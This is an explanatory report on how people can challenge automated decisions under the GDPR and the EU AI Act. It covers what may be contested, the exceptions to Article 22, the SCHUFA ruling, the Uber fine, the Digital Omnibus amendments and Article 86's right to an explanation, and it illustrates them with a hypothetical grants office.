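# Challenging automated decisions: EU legal rights and the design of review and redress

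## What it means to challenge an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that is made by software or based on its output. Public agencies use software to grant or stop benefits, universities use it to rank applicants and flag suspected cheating, and banks use it to decide who gets a loan. Challenging such a decision means asking the responsible body to reconsider it. People already dispute officials' decisions through complaints, internal appeals, ombudsmen and courts. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions on the Australian government's proposed AI ethics framework and found that most submitters envisaged the same routes for decisions by software, with an emphasis on review by a human. When software is involved, however, the affected person may not know it, and a single faulty rule produces the same error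 in every case that meets its conditions.

### Deciding, recommending, selecting

Some decisions are solely automated, meaning that no human has any meaningful part in them. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, gives the example of a person who applies for a loan on a website and gets an immediate yes or no from an algorithm and an automated credit search.

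In other cases, software makes a recommendation and an official decides. For example, software might score university applications while an admissions officer decides each one. Such a decision can be harder to dispute than the instant loan refusal because, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out, the affected person has to understand both the model's recommendation and how the human reached a decision in light of it.

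Software may also only select people for investigation. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* reports that DUO used a risk-profiling system between 2012 and 2023 to choose whose living arrangements to check, and that the system discriminated by race and by economic and social situation. The system led to home visits and did not itself take money from students. But Ad Valvas, the journal of VU Amsterdam, reports that inspectors needed only a plausible case that a student had given false information, and that the student bore the burden of proof in cases of doubt.

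Selecting someone for a check is already an adverse decision if it harms them before a human has looked properly at their case. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used Home Office travel data to look for parents who had moved abroad and lost their right to child benefit. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025 and suspended payments as soon as it opened each one. After a pilot, HMRC had dropped its main upfront check, which searched payroll records for signs that the parent was still working in the UK. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that of roughly 23,700 cases closed by late July 2026, about 14,400 concerned people who were eligible after all.

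### Two laws and an invented grants office

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, governs the handling of personal data. It places most of its duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. For some of the decisions it permits, it gives the affected person the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision.

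The AI Act, which followed in 2024, regulates AI systems by risk and sets stricter duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in education and public benefits. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on these systems, even when the system only assists a human.

A hypothetical student grants office receives 20,000 applications a year. Its software compares each application with official records and refuses 3,000 before any official has read the file. In 240 of those refusals (8%), the student was entitled to the grant. Nobody at the office knows which 240, because its records look the same for wrong refusals as for correct ones.

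### Why let people challenge at all

One reason to allow challenges is to correct the invented office's 240 wrong refusals. An applicant often knows something the office does not, such as that a record is out of date, and can point it out in a challenge. The other reason also applies to the 2,760 applicants whom the office refused correctly. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, a study of AI in courtrooms, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) distinguish the instrumental value of contestation, which lies in correcting errors, from its intrinsic value, which lies in respect for the person's dignity. If contestation has this intrinsic value, an office owes people reasons and a hearing even when the hearing changes nothing.

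The fairness argument also has a more practical version. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on Tom Tyler's research into procedural justice, which found that people accept decisions more readily, even unfavourable ones, when they have had a say, been treated respectfully and neutrally, and received an explanation they can understand. Abiri says people need "a credible second look".

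A system can serve one of these reasons without serving the other. If only errors mattered, the invented office could re-examine a random sample of refusals each month and correct the mistakes it found without hearing from any applicants, but this would not serve the second reason. A system that relies only on challenges leaves the people harmed by errors to find them. Several of the Australian submissions made this objection, and some added that a person can hardly detect discrimination from a single refusal. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest in addition to regulation of whole systems, which seems the right answer to the objection.

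### Feedback, challenge and redress

The City of Amsterdam keeps a public register of algorithms, and each entry includes a form for comments. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a system from the register that was designed to estimate whether a reported home was an illegal holiday let, so that civil servants could decide which reports to pursue. A comment sent through the form is feedback that may help the city improve the system, but on its own it does not oblige anyone to act.

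For their interviews, the researchers also wrote a mock warning letter, modelled on the city's procedures, that gave the owner six weeks to send an objection to a named department. Such an objection is a challenge, and the department has to answer it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition. It covers 43 real disputes over AI in which people made specific demands of identifiable organisations, and it excludes general criticism and online discussion.

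Redress is the remedy for a wrong decision, such as a correction, a new decision, compensation or an apology. A successful challenge does not always lead to full redress, or to any. HMRC apologised to eligible parents, backdated their payments and offered compensation to those who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each, according to the National Audit Office. People who never challenged a decision can also receive redress. In the DUO affair, the Dutch government repaid all the fines and the grants that had been reclaimed, and it has since announced further compensation of up to 2,000 euros, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation*.

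Computer scientists often write about "recourse", meaning the changes a person could make to get a different result from the model, such as paying off a debt before applying for another loan. Recourse in this sense differs from a challenge because it takes the decision to be correct rather than disputing it.

### Six steps

A working mechanism has six steps. At the invented grants office they would run as follows.

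1. Notice: the office tells the applicant that it has refused the grant, that software made the decision, and that the applicant can challenge it.
2. Explanation: the office gives an account of how it reached this particular refusal, including the facts and the rule it used.
3. Challenge: the applicant asks the office to reconsider, with whatever argument or evidence there is.
4. Human review: a person with the power to change the refusal looks at the case again.
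5. Redress: if the refusal was wrong, the office pays the grant with arrears and makes good other harm.
6. Repair of the system: the office traces the cause of the error, corrects it, and looks for other applicants whom the same fault has hit.

The submissions that Lyons and colleagues read describe a similar sequence, which starts with knowing about the decision and ends with receiving a new one. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, sets out another version and warns that real disputes are seldom this orderly. Neither sequence has a separate step for repair, though Diakopoulos includes a redesigned system among the possible results of a challenge. Abiri calls for remedies that fix "both outcomes and rules", and the failures described below suggest why fixing the rules needs its own step.

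A person cannot begin to challenge an automated decision without being told about it. The AI Now Institute, a US research centre whose work Lyons and colleagues summarise, found that some American states used algorithms and failed to tell people that a decision had been made. A person who is told about a decision but given no explanation can object, but can only guess at the grounds. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites the Houston teachers who lost their contracts after an algorithmic assessment and had little information about how it worked out its result or how to contest it. Pi and colleagues add that claims of proprietary secrecy at first kept Houston's educators from reviewing the model.

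A simpler failure is the lack of a channel for appeals. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Users often found no instructions for starting an appeal, and some complained that they never received a reply. If there is a channel but no human review, the office can only rerun the same software on the same record, which will normally produce the same refusal. If there is review but no redress, the student can win the appeal but still has no money for the rent already owed.

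Robodebt, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by averaging people's income over time, is the clearest example of what happens when repair is left out. People challenged those debts, and independent review worked in individual cases. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, reporting the findings of a royal commission, gives 431 cases in which a tribunal was not satisfied that debts calculated this way were accurate. Another 114 decisions accepted averaging, but the commission found that they had not considered the relevant law. The department neither appealed against the adverse rulings nor gave up the method. Because the first tier of the tribunal sat in private and did not publish its decisions, few outsiders could see the pattern. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) included a system for bringing tribunal cases that raise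 significant legal or policy issues to the attention of senior officials.

HMRC did better on this point, but only after the harm was done. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025. When it resumed in March 2026, it had restored the upfront payroll check and gave parents a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments.

### What a person may dispute

"The decision is wrong" can mean four different things.

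The facts may be wrong, or the body may have applied its rule wrongly to correct facts. Some parents flew out of Northern Ireland and came home by land through the Republic of Ireland. The travel data showed a departure but no return, so HMRC treated them as possible emigrants. An error of the second kind occurs if the invented grants office exempts self-supporting students from its limit on parental income, but its software applies the limit to one of them and refuses the grant. The refusal is a mistake even though every figure on the file is accurate.

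A person may instead accept that the body applied its rule correctly but object to the rule or the model itself. The Dutch childcare benefits system, one of the cases Pi and colleagues studied, treated foreign or dual nationality as a risk factor, and correcting a parent's file would not have changed that. Finally, a person may object to the use of automation at all. In some of the study's disputes over grading, public surveillance and military systems, the challengers argued that AI should not be used for these purposes, however well it performed.

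These disputes require different information. Diakopoulos gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high relative to income. An applicant who thinks the figure is wrong needs to see it, while one who thinks the threshold is unfair needs the bank's reasons for having it, which Diakopoulos calls a justification rather than an explanation. The disputes may also need different people to settle them, since a caseworker can correct an income figure but usually has no authority to change the rule. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a proposal for AI in the governance of public space, therefore provides separate routes. Residents could contest a single output, ask for a pause when a city uses a system beyond its stated scope, or, where harm is systematic, trigger an audit or a review of whether to keep the system.

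Most people seem to begin with their own case. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people with experience of letting out a home, and all of them first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. A list of weighted data features did not satisfy them. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." Interviewees who knew little about AI still questioned the policy behind the decision and the legality of using AI. Those who knew more tended to raise bias and privacy as well, and it was mainly people with experience of AI fairness who raised faults in the model's development. Participants thought that challenging the system itself would be more feasible in a group. The sample was small and the warning letter was hypothetical, so the interviews indicate what people would raise but not how often.

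What people dispute can also change. In Idaho, a formula cut some people's Medicaid care budgets, and they could not examine it because the state called it a trade secret. They argued instead that the state had denied them any meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts. That argument led to a court-mandated replacement in 2017, but Pi and colleagues report that Idaho had still not fully put it in place when they wrote.

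## When the GDPR gives a right to contest a decision

The GDPR's right to contest a decision is in Article 22(3) and covers only some decisions that involve software. It depends on the two paragraphs before it. Paragraph 1 restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and words the restriction as a person's "right not to be subject to" them. Paragraph 2 permits such decisions in three situations, and paragraph 3 attaches safeguards, including the right to contest, to two of the three. Anyone applying the article has to take these conditions in order, because the right to contest does not apply to a decision that fails an early one.

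### What "solely automated" means

The GDPR does not define "decision", and European institutions interpret the word broadly. A letter refusing a benefit is plainly a decision, and so is blocking an account, even if nobody puts it in writing. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national supervisory authorities, does not rule out that an online platform's automated choice of content for a user could also be a decision, notably where it can have serious consequences for that person (*Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, 2026).

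Writing the rules or entering the data does not count as human involvement in a decision, because the people who did so never considered the case in question. In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party issued guidelines on automated decisions, which its successor, the EDPB, later endorsed. Under those guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely pass on whatever the software produces. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data.

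Human involvement must also come before the decision takes effect to keep that decision outside Article 22. Article 22(3) treats human intervention as something the affected person can obtain after software has decided, so offering a later review is not enough.

If a controller puts a competent official in charge of each decision, Article 22 does not apply, and neither does the right to contest in paragraph 3. A university applicant therefore has no claim under Article 22 if an admissions officer really weighed a software score before rejecting them. The applicant has to rely on other law, such as the university's appeal rules, the GDPR's right to have inaccurate data corrected or, for some systems, the AI Act's right to an explanation.

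### Legal and similarly significant effects

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status. The 2018 guidelines list the cancellation of a contract and the refusal of child or housing benefit as examples. A "similarly significant" effect does not change a person's legal position but matters about as much. The examples in recital 71 of the GDPR's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The guidelines add decisions on access to education, such as university admissions. Their criteria for significance are how strongly a decision affects someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination.

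Selection for an investigation is a borderline case. DUO used risk profiles to select students for home visits, but the students lost money only if a later decision went against them. One could argue that a home visit is intrusive enough to count by itself, or that the significant decision was the later one, which involved a human. Stopping a payment when an enquiry opens, as HMRC did with child benefit, affects the person at once. HMRC acted under UK law, but an EU agency that let software stop payments in this way would struggle to deny that the effect was significant.

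### Three exceptions and their safeguards

The first exception covers decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the affected person and the controller. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not "necessary" if the controller could reach the same goal by effective, less intrusive means. According to the guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may be unable to sift them without software. This would be hard to argue for an employer with only forty applications.

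A decision is also permitted if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable measures to protect the person. The remaining exception applies if the person freely gives explicit consent. Under Recital 43, consent is a doubtful basis where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller, in particular where the controller is a public authority.

A controller may base a permitted automated decision on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. It must also have suitable protections in place. Under Recital 71, solely automated decisions should not concern children. The 2018 guidelines do not treat this as an absolute ban, but they advise controllers generally not to rely on the exceptions to make such decisions about children.

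The safeguards differ according to the exception.

| What permits the decision | Source of the safeguards | Human intervention, a hearing and the right to contest |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity for a contract | Article 22(3) of the GDPR | Guaranteed |
| EU or national law | The law that authorises the decision | Dependent on that law, which must contain suitable measures |
| Explicit consent | Article 22(3) of the GDPR | Guaranteed |

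When an automated decision relies on a contract or consent, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 12, the controller must also make the right easy to use, act free of charge in ordinary cases and report within one month what it has done. It can extend that period by two months for complex or numerous requests. None of these provisions describes how to design a good review.

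When a law authorises an automated decision, the affected person has to check that law to see what protections it gives. France, for example, allows public bodies to take individual administrative decisions by algorithm if they disclose this and can explain in detail how the processing worked in the person's case. It forbids them to decide administrative appeals by software alone. Other member states may choose different protections, but within limits. Recital 71 lists human intervention and the chance to challenge the decision among the suitable safeguards, without limiting them to decisions based on contract or consent, and the EU's Court of Justice has relied on that recital in describing what an authorising law should contain. A statute that did not provide for human intervention would therefore be open to legal challenge.

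### The grants office under Article 22

Software alone decides each of the hypothetical grants office's 3,000 refusals, and each refusal denies a student a benefit that the grant rules may guarantee. The office therefore needs an exception.

The student grant body has no contract with its applicants, because it pays grants under a statute. It cannot rely on consent either if students who decline automated assessment cannot get a grant, since they have no free choice. That leaves authorisation by law, where the answer depends on the statute.

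If the statute permits automated refusals and gives students six weeks to file an objection with an official who can reverse the result, the office may continue to refuse grants automatically. A student who objects would then use the statutory procedure rather than Article 22(3). If the statute only sets out who is entitled to a grant, it is probably insufficient, because Article 22(2)(b) requires a law that authorises the decision and contains safeguards. All 3,000 refusals would then infringe the GDPR, including the 2,760 that were correct.

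The office might then ask an official to confirm each refusal. At thirty seconds a file, one official could confirm all 3,000 in 25 hours but would have no time to consider the relevant data, so the refusals would still be solely automated. If officials examined each file and had the power to grant the application, Article 22 would no longer apply.

### When a score is the decision

Many organisations buy scores from other companies and take the final decision themselves. The Court of Justice considered this arrangement in case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit information agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay and sends the result to lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA for access to the data and for the deletion of entries the applicant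 said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the weight of each factor, which it claimed was a trade secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, took the decisions.

The regional supervisory authority declined to act against SCHUFA. The applicant sued the authority in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could fall under Article 22. The Court answered that it does if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was insufficient.

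The Court's main reason was that the opposite answer would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision, the applicant could ask the bank how the score was produced, but the bank would generally not know. SCHUFA, which would know, would not have to provide the additional information that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court addressed what that information must include.

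After this ruling, a scoring company cannot avoid Article 22 just because a bank employee signs off on the decision. The company needs its own exception. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether German legislation on scoring could provide one.

The ruling does not specify how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". A score that determines the outcome in nearly every case qualifies and one that officials often disregard presumably does not, but the Court gave no percentage for the cases in between. The case also concerned a private scoring agency and private contracts, so applying the ruling to public bodies relies on analogy, though the gap in protection would be the same. If an outside company scored the invented office's 20,000 applications, and officials signed refusals for the 3,000 lowest scores and almost never departed from the list, the score itself could be the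 decision. If the company only processed data on the office's instructions, the office would still be the controller and have the controller's duties.

Records of how often officials depart from the score are therefore important evidence for anyone assessing such a system. They are not conclusive on their own, because officials may examine the file properly and agree with a score that is accurate.

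### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Lawyers long disagreed about whether people have to invoke the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision in Article 22 of the GDPR. Some argued that it works like a right to object, so the controller may automate decisions until the affected person objects. The word "right" and the article's place in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights support this view. Others argued that the article forbids these decisions from the start unless an exception applies.

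The exceptions strongly support reading Article 22(1) as a prohibition, because requiring explicit consent or an authorising law beforehand would make little sense if controllers could automate decisions freely until somebody objected. A right that applied only on request would also do little for people who never learn that software decided their case. The Working Party adopted this reading in 2018, and the Court of Justice confirmed it in the SCHUFA judgment, describing Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it.

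If students had to invoke the right, the invented grants office, without an authorising law, would have to reconsider only the refusals of those who objected. Under a prohibition, it may not issue any of the 3,000 refusals without such a law.

South Korea's amended data protection law seems closer to the first model. According to the EDPB, it gives people a right to refuse an automated decision, or request an explanation, if the decision significantly affects their rights or obligations.

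### The Uber fine

Drivers for ride-hailing companies brought some of the early court cases on Article 22. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic. This reversed the ruling of a lower court, which had accepted Uber's account of its reviews. The appeal court also ordered Uber and its competitor Ola to give drivers more information about automated decisions.

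A separate complaint from France led to a much larger sanction. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French supervisory authority, the CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the complaint represented 171 drivers, and the case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands, so the Dutch supervisory authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation. It fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026.

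The authority objected that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers they had flagged for possible fraud and deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. Signs of fraud included taking unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

The reasoning follows the stages of Article 22. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the deactivations were automated decisions because no human took part in making them. They affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot carry passengers or earn money through the platform. The authority concluded that Uber had broken the prohibition, so in its view no exception applied.

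It also found a breach of Article 13, which requires a controller to tell people about automated decision-making when it collects their data. Drivers had not received enough of this information. Article 13 gives people part of the notice they need to challenge a decision, but it covers the system in general, not the moment when a particular driver loses access.

Uber told Reuters that it strongly disagreed with the decision and that its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and were not made permanent without human review. It denied ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivations in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

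These arguments address different parts of the case. Whether software alone permanently removed drivers with low ratings is a disputed fact. The claim that fraud suspensions were brief concerns how significant they were and doesn't establish who imposed them. A procedure for disputing a suspension afterwards does not mean a human took part in the original decision. The figure of 126 covers one year and one ground for deactivation, so it excludes the temporary fraud suspensions. That figure may still matter to the size of the fine, which Sterling reports the authority calculated as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover.

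Uber has ended the practices, according to the EDPB, and has appealed against the fine. No court has given a final ruling. If the courts uphold the authority's approach, controllers will find it hard to treat an automatic suspension as a harmless temporary measure when it cuts off someone's income.

On 11 November 2026 the EDPB announced that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027 will examine automated decision-making in hiring, including tools that use AI to screen candidates. Supervisory authorities that choose to take part will look at compliance with the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and with the related right of access.

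### The proposed amendment

The wording of Article 22 may soon change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Commission's text, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22. Those paragraphs currently begin with a person's right. The replacement would state that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects may be based solely on automated processing only if one of the three exceptions applies.

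Decisions outside the exceptions would still be unlawful, so the proposal would not reduce Article 22 to a right to object. But removing the word "right" could weaken the position of individuals who rely on the article in court. The proposal would keep paragraph 3, which includes the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's view and to contest the decision.

The bigger change in the Commission's version is that a controller could use the contract exception even if a human could take the same decision. At present, a student who applies to a bank for a loan can argue that automation is unnecessary because the bank has staff who could assess the application. The change would defeat that argument. The proposed recital would require the bank to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but the bank would not have to compare them with assessment by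 a person. The change would not help the invented grants office, which does not decide under a contract.

The Commission also wants to relax the duty to inform people under Article 13 in simple, low-risk relationships. This change would not apply to controllers that make automated decisions that Article 22 covers.

The Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the European Parliament must both agree to the proposal. The Council's first draft, of 20 February 2026, dropped the amendment to Article 22. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society organisations, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), though it argued in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the safest course was to reject the whole package.

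The amendment came back in April in a milder form. The Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps the prohibition and the reference to a person's right, and leaves the three exceptions as they are. The Commission's point about contracts moved to recital 38, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be taken without software. A bank would certainly cite the recital, but recitals guide interpretation and do not bind by themselves, so a court could give it less weight than the Commission's wording in the article.

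Further drafts followed, and the governments' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, identifies it as document 14756/26. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The April note is evidence of the Council's direction on Article 22, but not of the wording the ambassadors agreed in October.

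That wording is best read in the original layout of the October document, because the Council marks additions in bold and strikes through deletions, and plain-text copies lose both. In a plain-text copy of the February draft, the Commission's version of Article 22 appears intact, although the governments' draft had deleted it.

Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, as Rijo reports, and Rudl expects a common position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. The existing Article 22 applies until a change to it takes effect, so a bank that leaves loan decisions to software still has to show why the contract makes that necessary.

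## What the AI Act gives affected people

Most of the AI Act works like product-safety law. Providers must design and test high-risk AI systems to a set standard, deployers must use them properly, and public authorities check both. Article 86, on the right to an explanation, is unusual because affected people can invoke it directly.

The European Parliament added this right in June 2023; neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position had an equivalent. A legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), calls it the Act's only individual right in the strict sense. Wendehorst had drafted proposals for such rights in an earlier opinion for the same ministry.

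### Who can ask, and for what

A person has this right under Article 86 when a deployer has made a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The annex lists sensitive uses in eight points, and Article 86 covers all of them except point 2, which deals with safety components in critical infrastructure.

The affected person makes the request to the deployer, so a rejected applicant asks the university, not the company that built its software. This works less well when one company runs the system and another makes the decision. A bank that buys credit scores might argue that it does not use the scoring system, and the scoring company might argue that it did not refuse the loan. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap in Article 22 of the GDPR with its SCHUFA ruling, but that ruling may not apply to the AI Act.

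The article does not specify how far a decision must rest on the system's output. Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, so a deployer could argue that the right does not cover a student whose file an official also read. Wendehorst and Dorffner prefer a wider test, under which any use of the system counts if that kind of use can materially influence the result. They reason that, under the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 of the GDPR already covers many decisions that follow a score, and that legislators cannot have meant to enact a right that adds nothing. The argument is persuasive, but a court could give the recital more weight.

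The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect, as under Article 22, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The words "they consider" mean the person does not have to prove the harm before getting the explanation. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, most commentators think the legal effect has to be adverse too, so a student who received the full grant could not demand an explanation.

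The deployer must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A general account of how the software works would not be enough, because the main elements of the decision concern the person's own case. Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer, whereas the GDPR normally allows one month.

Article 86 limits the right in two ways. Under paragraph 2, EU law, or national law that complies with it, may exclude or restrict the right for particular uses of AI. A statute that keeps a tax authority's fraud detection methods confidential might do this. Under paragraph 3, the article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right.

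### A refusal that an official signs

Suppose the invented grants office replaces its software with a model trained on past cases. The model scores all 20,000 applications and recommends refusing 3,000. Officials with the power to approve grants read each of those files and consider all the relevant data before deciding. They have the same incomplete records as before, so they refuse all 3,000 students, including the 240 who are entitled to a grant.

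One of the 240 supports herself, but an old record lists her as dependent on her parents. Article 22 does not help her, because a human really decided her case. Article 86 could help if it is in force for this system and the grant falls under Annex III. The office would then have to tell her that a model had recommended refusal before the official opened her file, and that the official refused because her parents' income was above the limit. From this she could see that the office had relied on an outdated record.

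However, Article 86 does not oblige the office to reconsider its decision. To get a new decision, she needs to use another right, such as the objection procedure in the law on student grants. A request under Article 86 does not extend the time limit for objecting, so if that law allows six weeks, she should object at once and add to her arguments later.

### Education and benefits in Annex III

Annex III classifies systems by the purpose for which the provider intends them. In education and vocational training, it lists systems intended to:

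- determine access or admission to an institution, or assign people to one;
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning;
- assess the level of education that a person will receive or be able to access;
- monitor students and detect prohibited behaviour during tests.

Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance and services, including healthcare. It also lists systems they use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim such benefits. The same point covers credit scoring, except systems used to detect financial fraud.

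Some of the systems described in this report are hard to classify under the annex. A means-tested student grant that pays for rent and food is arguably an "essential" benefit, but the annex does not mention student finance. DUO's risk profiles selected students for home visits, which led to decisions about grants, but the profiles did not themselves determine eligibility, so a similar system might fall outside the list. A detector that checks coursework for AI-written text does not obviously monitor behaviour "during tests", although it could count as evaluating learning outcomes if its result affects the mark.

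The software must also be an AI system. Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The grants office's original software, which compared applications with official records, may therefore fall outside the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such requirement and would still apply to it.

The Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026 and concluded three days later that Annex III needed no immediate changes, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports.

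### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed purpose is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. Article 6(3) gives four situations in which this exception can apply: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a human has already completed, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work. Software that sorts incoming grant applications by type of document would probably qualify. A system with a listed purpose is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate them.

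The provider makes this assessment itself. It must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment kept the registration requirement but reduced the information the provider must enter. National authorities can ask for the documented assessment, but the affected person has no matching right, so they may find it hard to tell whether the provider was entitled to the exemption.

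Commentators disagree about whether the exemption also limits Article 86, which refers simply to high-risk systems "listed in Annex III". According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, most think it does, because an exempt system is by definition not high-risk. The objection is that deployers could then avoid explaining anything by claiming that their software played only a minor part. Wendehorst and Dorffner sensibly propose that Article 86 should not apply if the provider has validly taken the system out of the high-risk category, but that the deployer of a high-risk system should not be able to avoid the article by arguing that it used the system only for minor tasks in the particular case.

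### Duties that support a challenge

People who do not know that a deployer used AI have no reason to ask about it, so Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system. This duty is wider than Article 86 because it also covers decisions with minor effects and systems that gave only some assistance. Recital 93 adds that the deployer should mention the right to an explanation.

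Someone who only suspects that a deployer used AI is in a weak position if the deployer stays silent. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that the deployer should have to give some account of how it reached the decision when there are objective signs of AI use, such as the systems being common in the sector. They accept that this burden must stay modest, because it is hard for a deployer to prove that it did not use AI. The Act contains no such rule, so any duty to give this account depends on how courts apply the general law.

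The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their output, watch for the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or override it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties do not entitle an affected person to human review. For example, an official oversees the grants model by monitoring it and correcting its recommendations, whether or not any student has complained.

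Article 27 requires some deployers to include complaint mechanisms in a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems must carry out this assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe who is likely to be affected, the risks of harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs, including their internal governance and how people can complain.

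The deployer therefore has to think about complaints before the first decision. But Article 27 sets no deadline for answering a complaint and no qualifications for the person who handles it. The grants office could satisfy the wording by giving only an email address and the name of a responsible manager. Since the 2026 amendment, the assessment can refer to or reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing. The Commission's AI Office must also supply a questionnaire template. Both save work, but a questionnaire makes it easier to fill in the section on complaints without designing a procedure.

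### When the rules start to apply

The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, alongside changes to the GDPR. The AI Act changes moved much faster and became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. Recital 40 attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that did not yet exist.

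| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act begins to apply in general |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules for Annex III systems begin to apply, including Articles 6, 14, 26 and 27 |
| 2 August 2030 | Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The last date comes from Article 111(2), which deals with systems already on the market or in service when the high-risk rules start. The Act applies to the providers and deployers of those systems only if the design changes significantly after that point. Recital 39 extends this exception to later units of a model if the provider lawfully sold one unit of it before the date.

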